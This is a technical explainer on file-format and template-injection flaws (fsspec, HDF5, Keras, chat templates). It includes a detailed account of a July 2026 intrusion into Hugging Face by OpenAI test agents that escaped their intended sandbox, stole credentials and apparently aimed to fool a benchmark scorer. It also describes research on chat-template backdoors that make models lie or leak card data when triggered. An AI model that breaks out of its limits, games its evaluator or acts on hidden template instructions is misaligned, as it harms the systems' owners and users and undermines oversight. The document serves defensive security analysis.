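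On 15 July 2026, a maintainer at Hugging Face proposed raising the fsspec version in `datasets`, saying this would fix errors in the dataset viewer for WebDataset, a format that stores training examples in archive files. The day before, users had reported that the whole viewer service was down, and Hugging Face had replied that it wanted to bring the viewer back "for good". The timing makes a connection with the intrusion plausible, but there is no mention of one in the proposal or the replies. The proposal was still open on 16 July.

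The old behaviour appears to have no CVE, an entry in a public register of security flaws that many scanning tools use to decide whether an installed package is dangerous. Version 2026.4.0 of fsspec runs unrestricted Jinja2 on every `gen` rule, but before the intrusion Meterian, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, described it as safe to use because it had no known vulnerabilities.

An operator may not know that a reference file is involved, because the uploader can choose the prefix. A scanner that reports nothing is misleading for that operator, and the one line in the changelog is easy to miss. Those problems remain even if one accepts the argument against a CVE, which is that fsspec followed its specification and its maintainers never promised that reference files from strangers were safe to open.

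The newest release on Python's package index is fsspec 2026.9.0. The changelog lists no return to the old default, so this release presumably still ignores `gen` rules unless the caller asks for them, and then renders them in the sandbox. After version 2026.7.0, the changelog lists two other fixes to the reference file system. One keeps copied files inside the directory the caller chose, which matters because the uploader's keys become file names. The other keeps reads within the byte range an entry specifies. The changelog lists no new restriction on entries that point to the local disk.

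Operators should check the installed version of fsspec itself, for example with `pip show fsspec`. The `datasets` version only limits which fsspec versions the installer can choose, and an old worker image can still contain the unrestricted code long after the maintainers replaced it.

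## File formats that read other files

A worker can disclose its own files without rendering a template. HDF5 (Hierarchical Data Format, version 5) is a binary format for large arrays of numbers. Like a reference specification, an HDF5 file can contain the name of another file, an offset and a size, and the software that opens it will read those bytes. *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) reports the format's use in climate archives, NASA's Earth observations, aerospace simulations and machine-learning models, so a service that converts scientific data will eventually receive HDF5 files.

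### How an HDF5 file stores a dataset

In HDF5, a "dataset" is a single array inside a file, such as a grid of temperatures. Each dataset has a header that records its shape, the type of its elements and the location of the raw data. The raw data is usually in the same file, either in one block or in many compressed pieces.

With external raw storage, the header instead lists one or more outside files. A real header is binary, but its content could look like this:

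```
dataset    temperature
shape      1000
type       8-byte floating-point number
external   name: readings.bin   offset: 512   size: 8000
```

If an instrument writes plain binary files, a researcher can describe `readings.bin` in a tiny HDF5 file that skips the instrument's 512-byte preamble, without copying any data. A program then reads `temperature` with the same function call as any other dataset, and its programmer may never learn that a second file is involved.

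The outside file can be in any format, not just HDF5, because the library decodes its bytes as whatever type the header declares. If the header declares one-byte integers, a text file containing `north` comes back as 110, 111, 114, 116 and 104, the character codes of its letters. Anyone who receives those numbers can turn them back into text.

### From the header to the disk and back

Suppose a stranger uploads an HDF5 file and a worker opens it to make a preview table.

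1. The worker asks the HDF5 library for the first rows of `temperature`.
2. The library reads the header and finds the external entry.
3. The library asks the operating system to open the file with that name. The operating system checks whether the worker's account may read it.
4. The library moves to the offset, reads the bytes, decodes them and returns an array to the worker.
5. The worker puts the array into a table, and the service shows the table to the uploader.

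Step 3 depends on the worker's permissions, not the uploader's. The HDF Group, which maintains the format and its main library, explains in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that the library has no identity or privileges of its own, so it can read exactly what its host process can read. If the worker's account can't read the file, the attempt fails. The worker is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, although it discloses a file rather than overwriting one as the compiler did.

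The uploaded file contains only a name and two numbers, with no secret or program. If the uploader opens it on their own computer, it returns data from that computer.

### Why attackers read /proc/self/environ

An attacker who can read any file still has to guess which files exist. On Linux, `/proc/self/environ` requires no guessing because its path is the same for every process. The `/proc` directory presents information about running processes as files, and `/proc/self` always refers to the process that opens it. The `environ` file there holds that process's environment variables.

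On almost any Linux worker, a process can normally read its own environment variables from a file at the same fixed path, regardless of how the operator arranged the disk. A single read exposes any tokens stored in those variables. The attacker at Hugging Face read this file.

Deleting a token from the environment after startup does not reliably hide it. `/proc/self/environ` shows the initial environment, so the token may still be readable there after a Python program removes it from `os.environ`.

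### Links, virtual datasets and plugins

Three other HDF5 features use data or code from outside the file. An external link points to an object in another HDF5 file. A virtual dataset combines parts of datasets from several HDF5 files into one array. A filter plugin is a code library that HDF5 loads to decode data, for example when a dataset uses an unusual compression method.

| Feature | What the uploaded file contains | What it can disclose | Can it load code? |
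|---|---|---|---|
| External raw storage | A file name, an offset and a size | Any file the process can read | No |
| External link | A file name and the path of an object inside it | HDF5 files | Not by itself |
| Virtual dataset | Names of source files and datasets | HDF5 files | Not by itself |
| Filter plugin | A filter's number and settings | Nothing directly | Yes, if a matching plugin is on the machine |

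Links and virtual datasets are less useful for disclosing data because they can't return a plain text file, but other people's private research data may well be in HDF5 files. A link can also lead to a second HDF5 file that uses external raw storage, and a checker that inspects only the first file will miss that storage.

An HDF5 file identifies a filter plugin by number but doesn't contain the plugin's code. The library searches certain directories on the machine for a plugin with that number and loads it into the running process, where it has all of the process's permissions. Someone who can only upload HDF5 files can choose among the installed plugins but can't add one. An attacker who can also write to a directory that the library searches can add a plugin and run their own code. Heber and Pourmal describe such a case in TensorFlow 2.17.0, a machine-learning library that looked for HDF5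 plugins in an unsecured location (CVE-2026-2492). A local user with few permissions could leave a plugin there and have it run with another user's permissions. A conversion service could create the same problem by unpacking uploaded archives into a plugin directory.

Operators who don't need plugins can turn them off by setting the environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::`. A single program can also refuse plugins for itself by calling `H5PLset_loading_state(0)`. The HDF Group's *Programmatic Control of Dynamic Plugins* says this function was added because the environment variable affects every program that sees it. With plugins off, datasets that depend on one become unreadable, which a public preview service can probably tolerate.

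HDF5 2.2.0 added optional digital signatures for plugins, according to The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)* (2026). After upgrading, somebody still has to build the library with signatures required, protect a store of trusted keys and sign the approved plugins, as Heber and Pourmal explain. A signature shows only where a plugin came from, so a signed plugin can still have bugs.

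Some software built on HDF5 runs code stored in the file. The HDF5-UDF extension computes a dataset's values with a function written by the file's author. Its *Security considerations* describes "trust profiles", which limit the operating-system calls that an author's functions may make. Keras, a library for building neural networks, ran Python code stored in old-style HDF5 models even when the caller had asked for safe mode (CVE-2025-9905, versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2). A worker with only the plain HDF5 library isn't exposed to either risk.

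### A file name that leaves its folder

Even a spreadsheet column can work as an external reference. Hugging Face's `datasets` library can load a folder of images together with a table that describes them:

```
file_name,station
north.jpg,North
south.jpg,South
```

The library found each image by joining `file_name` to the folder's path without properly checking the result. Because `..` means the parent directory, `photos/../notes.txt` refers to a file outside `photos`. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a crafted `file_name` could make the library read arbitrary local files. When the caller saved the dataset or pushed it to Hugging Face, the library embedded the contents of those files in its output.

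This flaw threatens people as well as unattended workers. A researcher might download a stranger's image collection, remove a few bad rows and publish the cleaned version without knowing that it now contains a private file from their laptop. Removing loading scripts in version 4.0 did not fix the flaw, because the attack requires only a line in a table.

The entry is inconsistent about whether `datasets` 5.0.0 is vulnerable. According to its description, the flaw affects versions through 5.0.0 and commit f989ef9 fixes it. Its list of affected versions also includes 5.0.0, but some of its machine-readable data gives 5.0.0 as the fixed version. Operators should treat 5.0.0 as vulnerable and check that their copy includes the commit.

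Programmers who write such a check sometimes search the name only for `..`, which misses absolute paths and symbolic links (disk entries that redirect to another location). It is safer to work out the final path first and then confirm that it is inside the folder.

### Three rounds of fixes in Keras

Keras stores model weights, the numbers a neural network has learned, in HDF5 files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026) reports that a weights file could use external raw storage to load part of a local file into the model. GitLab's advisory for the same flaw is *CVE-2026-1669* (2026).

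The demonstration in the advisory recovers the stolen bytes through ordinary use of the model. A simple layer of a neural network computes

y = Wx + b

where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b, the bias, is a list of numbers that the layer adds at the end. The demonstration took up to 128 bytes of a local file as the bias, which makes 32 four-byte numbers. If x is all zeros, Wx is zero too, so the output y is exactly b. Anyone who can query the model can then convert the output back into the file's text. Saving the model also copies the bytes into the new weights file, which its owner might share.

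Keras's safe mode did not help, because it restricts how Keras rebuilds program objects and doesn't cover weight loading. The advisory also reports success with an external link to `/etc/passwd`, a plain text file. That claim is doubtful, because an external link must point to an object in an HDF5 file. The library would open `/etc/passwd`, fail to recognise the format and stop.

OSV's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), published in February, describes a flaw in Keras 3.0.0 through 3.13.1. The developers fixed it in 3.12.1 for the older release series and in 3.13.2 for the newer one. However, the new check covered external raw storage but not virtual datasets, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), published in July. The developers fixed that in 3.12.2 and 3.14.1.

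In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026) added a third case. Keras by then had helper functions to reject external links, but two other parts of the code opened HDF5 files without calling them. This entry covers all versions up to 3.14.0, which would include 3.12.2, so the first release outside all three ranges is 3.14.1.

The Keras developers knew about the problem from the first report and still needed several attempts to fix it. An HDF5 file can refer to another file in several ways, and an application has to check for each one everywhere it opens a file.

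### Who was at fault

In August 2026, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference called the disclosure route at Hugging Face "a vulnerability in HDF5 dataset parsing" and "the HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF Group quoted and rejected both phrases later that month. It pointed out that the first version of the file format specification defines external data files, and that the library has supported them since HDF5 1.0.0 in November 1998. The attacker's files were valid, and the library read them correctly. In the group's view, the vulnerability was in a service that opened strangers' files while it had access to secrets.

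The Group also has a practical reason to care about the label. Someone who hears of an HDF5 vulnerability will probably update HDF5 and assume the problem is gone. Updating would not have protected Hugging Face, which fixed the problem by changing its own dataset-processing software.

The Group is right that the parser did not fail. The first Black Hat phrase might mean only that Hugging Face parsed HDF5 datasets unsafely, which would be hard to dispute. "The HDF5 vulnerability" is harder to defend because it places the flaw in HDF5. The public records of the Keras flaws attribute them to Keras, even though they involve the same HDF5 feature.

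However, the feature's age and documentation are weak evidence that it is safe. Several of the template engines that Kettle attacked in 2015 also had documented features for running commands. A better argument against the Group is that its library follows outside references by default and makes them hard to refuse. Heber and Pourmal report that the maintainers of h5py, the main Python interface to HDF5, considered checking every dataset for external storage. They called this possible but laborious, and h5py had no direct way to enforce a ban on it.

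Other projects show that a format's maintainers can take on more of this work. ONNX is a format for machine-learning models that can also keep data in separate files. ONNX's *External Data Security* assumes an attacker controls the model file and considers symbolic links at several points in a path. It also covers malicious sizes, such as a negative length that makes the reader return the whole file. Docs.rs' *hdf5-reader 0.4.0* documents an independent HDF5 reader for Rust that lets an application supply a "resolver", code that handles references to external files. This setting makes programmers aware of a choice they may not notice when they use the standard library.

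The HDF Group has conceded much of this. Heber (2026), its executive director, wrote soon after the intrusion that "'Working as designed' does not resolve the issue". In its August post, the Group also accepted responsibility for adapting a feature designed in 1998 for trusted scientific work to public services that take uploads from anyone. The two sides now disagree mainly about the word "vulnerability".

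The HDF Group's audit assigns the urgent work to others. Of its 14 formal findings, the only one rated Critical concerns the Hugging Face service, and the audit lists no immediate action for the Group. One of the two auditors, Heber, is from the Group, so it was partly auditing itself. The audit follows a principle in the Group's *Released* that whichever component supplies the authority is responsible for the policy on its use. This makes sense for file permissions, because HDF5 can't determine which files a particular worker should read. It is a less convincing reason to leave all refusals to applications, since every one of these reads passes through the HDF5 library.

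The HDF5 library itself may also have a related flaw. Heber and Pourmal mention a case in which it opens an external file before checking that the requested segment is valid, but they did not evaluate this case. If the flaw is real, HDF5 has the same problem as fsspec, whose `int()` check ran after the step it was supposed to control.

### The untrusted-file profile and issue 6618

The Group plans an "untrusted-file profile", a set of restrictions that a program could select when it opens a file from an unknown source. Access to outside resources would be visible to the program and off by default. The audit proposes four profiles, called `legacy`, `trusted-fast`, `untrusted-strict` and `forensic`. Each would set rules for external files and plugins, and limit memory and how far compressed data may expand. An application that needs external files could allow them from one approved directory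 and log each access.

Heber and Pourmal want the library to enforce these rules when it opens the outside file. A separate scanner can approve an upload, but someone may change the file, or the target of a symbolic link, before the worker reads it.

A prototype called H5Policy already inspects HDF5 files under four such profiles, but it is separate from the library. The Group can't simply copy its code into HDF5, because H5Policy uses the GPLv3 licence and HDF5 uses the more permissive BSD licence. The HDF Group's *H5Policy × SSP SIG integration* lists five security controls for which the prototype has produced test evidence. They include refusing to follow external links and classifying the source paths of virtual datasets, but the list does not include external raw storage, the feature used against Hugging Face.

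GitHub issue 6618, which came out of the h5py discussion, is a request for HDF5 itself to provide a common way to block external raw storage, external links and virtual dataset sources before the library follows them. As of 27 August 2026, the discussion had produced proposals for policies and programming interfaces, but no released control. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, posted on 23 August, The HDF Group asked people who run services what the profile should permit and which legitimate uses it might break. The Group's *Safety, Security, and Privacy* forum page showed no replies to the post in early September, though the post also invited comments on GitHub.

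Until HDF5 has such a control, an application must itself inspect each dataset and link before reading any data. The existing setting `HDF5_EXTFILE_PREFIX` can't reliably confine external files to one directory, because the library applies it only to relative names and not to absolute paths such as `/proc/self/environ`. The h5py maintainers advise opening truly untrusted files in a sandbox.

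## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI's AI models, which the company was testing to see how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI based the test on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark led by researchers at UC Berkeley. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the benchmark covers 898 real vulnerabilities, and each task gives the model a program and one of its flaws to exploit. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. OpenAI did not intend the models to reach the public internet, but some of them could do so from 8 July.

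According to OpenAI, two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public in a version with the normal safeguards. The other, an internal research model of similar size trained for persistence and for working in groups, drove most of the intrusion. Each model ran as many separate agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents shared credentials and techniques on a message board they had improvised.

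Hugging Face knew none of this when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI made a public statement the next day. On 27 July, Hugging Face published its detailed technical timeline. According to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the company recovered some of the attackers' logs from an outside machine that they had used as a base, then matched those logs with records from its own platform.

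### The remote fetches that failed

The agents needed write access to Hugging Face to upload anything. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials on the message board.

An early malicious dataset contained an instruction for the worker to fetch an address inside Hugging Face's cloud network. Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed internal address, where a machine can look up its own settings and obtain temporary credentials. A worker can often reach that address even though an outsider on the internet can't. Getting a server to make such a request on an outsider's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), another case of the confused deputy.

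This attempt failed because the address allowlist in Hugging Face's `datasets` library rejected the request with the error "not an hf path". Forkast reports that the list blocked every fetch from outside the platform. According to Hatagale, the agents then stopped asking the worker to fetch remote resources and got it to act on local ones.

### Reading the worker's files

On 11 July, an agent published a dataset that used HDF5 external raw storage. The worker that opened the dataset read its own environment variables from `/proc/self/environ` and treated them as rows of data. The agent then collected the rows through `/first-rows`, Hugging Face's public endpoint for dataset previews.

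The malicious configuration gave each target file its own split. According to Hatagale, a split named `envu8` returned the environment variables, while `mainu8` and `startu8` returned the worker's source code. Programmers often write "u8" for an unsigned 8-bit integer, so the agents presumably declared the files' contents as one-byte numbers.

At this point the agents had a working production credential, though they had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines. Agents in other test runs used the same method and shared the credential. One GPT-5.6 agent took a dataset-server credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Another agent got a valid pair of credentials for cloud storage.

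The stolen source code may also have helped with the next step, though it is hard to say how much. Both `datasets` and fsspec are public, so the agents could have found the template injection by reading them.

Later the same day, OpenAI reports, an agent used HDF5 in a different way, triggering a heap over-read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory into adjacent memory. The worker returned a limited piece of its own memory. No file format requires a program to do this, so some component on the worker must have had a bug, but OpenAI does not say which one. The HDF Group's defence of its library does not cover the over-read. If the bug was in the HDF5 library, operators would need an update as well as better isolation.

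### From arithmetic to running Python

The template injection used an fsspec reference specification. According to Forkast, an agent put `{{ 7*7 }}` in a field meant for a numeric offset, and the worker rendered it as 49. Because fsspec rendered offsets only in `gen` rules, the agents probably used such a rule, unless Hugging Face had modified the library.

This test was inconspicuous because 49 is a valid offset, so fsspec's `int()` check would have accepted it without an error. The agent could still have seen the effect, because a read starting at byte 49 returns different data from one starting at byte 0.

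An agent next confirmed that an expression in the reference file could run an operating-system command, but did not run one. OpenAI describes the Jinja2 expression as unsandboxed, which is consistent with fsspec versions before 2026.6.0. Soon afterwards, an agent used the same flaw to run a command on a production worker. OpenAI calls this the first known case of its agents running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

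An agent using GPT-5.6, the weaker of the two models, reproduced the exploit on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine running that worker. Those credentials let the agent read information about the machine and its own container, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its broader requests.

Running one command per uploaded dataset would have been slow. Later on 11 July, an agent used the injection to install a small Python script on the workers. Every five seconds, the script fetched a list of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the output to the same dataset. The agents read the output through Hugging Face's public API, the interface through which programs use the site.

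The agents never had to contact the workers directly, and the outside machine they used as a base had no network path to the cluster. A firewall rule blocking incoming connections from unknown machines would therefore not have affected this channel. Blocking the workers' own connections to Hugging Face would have stopped both the channel and the conversion service.

### Why the allowlist missed both routes

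The allowlist checked addresses that the `datasets` library was about to fetch. The HDF5 file was part of a dataset on Hugging Face, so its address was permitted. The path to `/proc/self/environ` was in a binary header inside the file. The HDF5 library, not `datasets`, opened that path, so the allowlist did not check it.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a slightly different explanation, in which the configuration pointed the splits directly at local paths and the allowlist checked only remote addresses. If that were right, a search of the YAML text could have found the attack. But external raw storage keeps the path in the HDF5 header, and both OpenAI and Heber (2026) describe HDF5 files that referred to data on the server. A check would therefore have had to read the HDF5 headers.

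Jinja2 would already have run the attackers' expression in the template before an allowlist could inspect the addresses that a `gen` rule produced. Hatagale gives the prefix of the reference file's own address as `reference://`, which does not look like a Hugging Face path either, but doesn't explain how that address passed the check. The check may not have covered every address that reached fsspec.

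Forkast concludes that network defences were irrelevant to this attack, but that is fair only for the initial entry. The allowlist was a rule inside a Python library and applied only to code that used the library. Once the agents could run their own code on a worker, they contacted the metadata service directly and received the machine's temporary credentials. The library had earlier refused to fetch from that service, but the network still allowed the connection.

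### How far the agents got

The agents went from running code on one worker to holding administrator rights on several clusters in about thirteen hours. (A cluster is a group of machines managed together, here by Kubernetes, a system for running containers.) They ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. Hatagale attributes the speed to familiar configuration mistakes, including a single credential with full administrator rights that Hugging Face had shared between clusters. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and opened a draft change to a private one, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. It says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an earlier benchmark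 from Berkeley. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

noze gives the number of recovered actions for each day. They add up to 17,613, which is also the total on Hugging Face's animated replay of the incident.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
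| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry, then spread through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Most of the actions achieved nothing. Hatagale counted only 56, about 0.3%, that took data out of Hugging Face's systems. The agents could keep going after many failures, switching methods when one stopped working and returning to old leads later. A human team could also work through thousands of attempts, but it would probably take longer than a weekend.

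### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack. The company uses language models to sort through security data from its systems, and in its 16 July disclosure it credits them with connecting several signals and flagging the compromise. However, according to Hatagale, the monitoring system did not raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the engineers on call.

noze blames a different failure, saying that the security tools produced separate signals which nobody combined during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with the disclosure, which says that correlating the signals was what revealed the intrusion. It also fits the repair that Hugging Face announced: a high-severity signal now pages somebody within minutes, "any day of the week".

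The attack was busiest on a Saturday. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about two days after the agents ran their first command on a worker. Hugging Face's security team had already cut off network access by then. Hatagale does not give the time of the alert, so it is hard to judge how much an immediate page would have helped. If the alert came soon after that first command, a page could have given responders several hours before the agents became administrators.

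### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had closed the code-execution paths in its dataset processing. Strictly, that wording does not cover the HDF5 route, which read files without executing code. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, wrote after the July timeline that Hugging Face had closed both routes through the loader.

The company also removed the agents' access and rebuilt the machines they had compromised. It tightened its admission controls, the rules for which containers a cluster will start. During the attack, the agents had started containers with access to the host machine's whole disk. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service, which would stop code on a worker from collecting the machine's credentials there.

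Replacing stolen credentials was harder because responders had to find out which ones the agents had taken. According to noze, the agents had encoded much of their data, and an ordinary text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. The responders found the rest after they worked out the encoding. Replacing only the secrets found by the text search would have left most of the stolen ones valid. Hugging Face also began a wider, precautionary replacement of credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

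Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial AI models through their providers' services, but the safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company again.

### Where the accounts differ

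According to the 16 July disclosure, the attackers used "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection in a dataset configuration. The 27 July timeline also included the template injection, but listed the HDF5 file read instead of the remote-code loader. It said the injection and the file read had targeted the same loader.

The later version is more credible. Hugging Face wrote the disclosure within days of stopping the attack, while it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI's account, which draws on its own investigation of the agents' activity, also describes an HDF5 file read followed by a template injection, and states that the file read executed no commands. The first version would also be surprising because the `datasets` library had dropped support for loading scripts a year earlier. Hugging Face could have kept an old release of the library, but no later account says it did.

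Turning off `trust_remote_code` would not have stopped the HDF5 read or the template injection. An operator who read only the disclosure might still feel fairly safe after checking that the setting was off or that the library no longer supported it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face described the stolen data as "a limited set of internal datasets" and had not finished checking for customer data. By 27 July, it said the stolen data consisted of five customer datasets. In its report, OpenAI mentions rows from private datasets and a 731 MB private CyberGym file, but doesn't say which of these belong to the five.

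Hugging Face describes one agent, while OpenAI and METR describe hundreds. Hugging Face's logs came mainly from one outside machine, where the work of many agents could easily look like the work of one. Hugging Face did notice some odd behaviour that many agents working at once would explain. Elastic mentions agents repeating actions that had already succeeded, and suggests parallel workers or lost context as the cause.

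The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so it omits anything the agents did without leaving a record there. It also includes the preparations of 9 July, two days before the date OpenAI gives for the first compromise of a Hugging Face worker. The figure is still useful as a measure of how much activity a defender might have to search through.

The accounts also differ on the agents' access to the clusters. Hatagale says the agents became administrators on two clusters within one second. OpenAI's overview says they gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a highly privileged container in another, although the same report later refers to administrative and host-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters". The two accounts may describe the same events, since a privileged container can give an attacker control of the machine that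 runs it without making them an administrator of the cluster.

Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which studied the agents' messages and reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

The AI security company HiddenLayer has examined material that the agents left behind. Its study, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, catalogues 547 objects from two public repositories, of which the company retrieved 510. They include the source code of the agents' tools, four different systems for controlling compromised machines, the output of commands, and stolen files. HiddenLayer's summary of the study does not cover the dataset configurations, including how the agents wrote them or how many versions they tried.

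The collection shows that the agents exposed stolen data to other people. HiddenLayer's monitoring found the repositories and listed their contents automatically, and many of the stolen files were largely intact. Anybody else who found the repositories could have copied the files too.

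## Templates in model files, prompt files and agent frameworks

Almost every downloadable chat model comes with a template, which the model's publisher writes and the software that runs the model has to render. Prompt files and agent frameworks often use template engines too, because a prompt is usually fixed text with a few gaps to fill.

### Why a chat model needs a template

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. The model itself accepts only one continuous text. A chat template is the Jinja2 template that turns the list into that text. A minimal one could look like this:

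```
{% for m in messages %}
{{ m.role }}: {{ m.content }}
{% endfor %}
```

The tags with percent signs contain a loop, which writes out each message after its role. Real templates mark the start and end of each message with special tokens, which differ between model families. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model performs worse, or fails to answer, if the format doesn't match its training. Publishers therefore ship the right template with the model. Some templates run to hundreds of lines because they also handle tools, images and reasoning modes.

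Hugging Face's Transformers, a Python library for running models, looks for the template in the `chat_template` field of `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, stores it as a metadata string named `tokenizer.chat_template`. Anyone can read a `.jinja` file in a web browser, but the GGUF string is inside a binary file, often several gigabytes in size.

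Each new message changes the conversation, so the software renders the template again for every request. The messages enter as values, so Jinja2 doesn't evaluate expressions in them. The risk comes from the template's author, which may not be the company that trained the model. Large developers usually release full-size models, and volunteers convert them into smaller GGUF versions that run on ordinary computers. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. The files contained only 3,130 different templates, so most uploaders evidently reuse an existing one.

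### Templates that run code on the server

The best-known case is a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs run GGUF models. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the library took the template from the model's metadata, passed it to an unsandboxed `jinja2.Environment`, and rendered it whenever it built a prompt. The template's author could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model and sent it a message. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.2.72 by restricting what templates could do.

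OSV lists the flaw under CWE-76 rather than CWE-1336, the identifier for template injection, so a search for CWE-1336 could miss the main precedent.

Two years later, Stuart Beck found the same mistake in SGLang, an open-source server for language models, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The fault was in reranking, a function that sorts documents by their relevance to a query. When a program sent documents to `/v1/rerank`, SGLang rendered the model's chat template in an unrestricted Jinja2 environment, but only if the template contained a phrase typical of the Qwen3 reranking model. An attacker therefore had to include that phrase in the template. Once an operator loaded a malicious GGUF file, the next reranking request would run the attacker's code with the server's permissions.

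CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, considers servers that accept reranking requests from untrusted networks most at risk. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* suggests restricting access to the address that receives these requests if an operator can't update. This offers only partial protection, because the attacker's code arrives inside the model and an ordinary request from a colleague would also render it. Wiz also advises loading models only from verified sources, which is more useful because it keeps the malicious template off the server.

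CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and published its vulnerability note on 20 April 2026, before a patch was available. According to Wiz, the project merged a fix on 29 April, and version 0.5.11 contains it. The fix switches to `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, one of Jinja2's restricted modes. CERT/CC last updated its note on 27 April, so the note doesn't mention the fix. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), lists one code revision as affected and no range of releases, so a scanner that compares release numbers with it may find no match.

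vLLM, another open-source model server, let anyone who could send it a chat request include their own template. GCVE's *GHSA-6FVQ-23CW-5628* (2025) describes how such a template could use up the server's processor time or memory. Loops are enough to do this, since three nested loops of 10,000 passes each make a trillion steps. The flaw did not let users run commands, and the developers fixed it in version 0.11.0. Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620* points out that filtering only the `chat_template` field would have failed, because a user could put the same setting inside another field, `chat_template_kwargs`.

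### Templates that only change the prompt

A malicious template can also do harm without running any commands, by adding a sentence to the prompt. This requires only text and an ordinary condition, which any template engine has to support and a template sandbox would allow.

Fogel and colleagues, who work at the security company Pillar Security and at Fujitsu's European research arm, tested this with GGUF models. They added fewer than ten lines to each model's template and left the weights alone. Let m be the conversation and T(m) the prompt that the original template produces. The modified template T′ then produces

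T′(m) = p + T(m) if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

where p is a hidden instruction. The template places p in the system role, ahead of the operator's own instructions, because models learn in training to give that role the most weight.

In their main experiment, Fogel and colleagues asked each of 18 models 500 factual questions, using the original and modified templates, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. When the modified template was used with the trigger phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy hardly changed in the other combinations. Without the trigger, the modified template produces exactly the same prompt as the original. The wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones. For example, Nikola Tesla's father wanted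 him to become a priest, but a model under attack answered that his father wanted him to become a doctor.

The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy, modified template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

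Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. The Llama models fit this pattern well, but the Qwen models fit it badly, because the newer Qwen3 models were harder to exploit than Qwen2.5-7B.

In another experiment, the models' hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in their answers. They never did so without the trigger. With it, they included the address on average in 90% of cases when it was visible, 81% when it went into a hidden comment and 67% when they had to encode it.

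The same attack can make an agent take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent use invented card details to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on an ordinary checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in the three runs that didn't reach the checkout. The researchers also attacked a coding agent, using the trigger "make it production ready". The agent tidied up the web application it was building and inserted a script from the attacker's address without telling the developer.

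These demonstrations had only a few runs each, but larger tests support their findings. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's task in 69% of triggered runs, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. In most of the runs where the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or used up its token budget before it finished reasoning, and Fogel and colleagues do not attribute its lower rate to recognising the attack.

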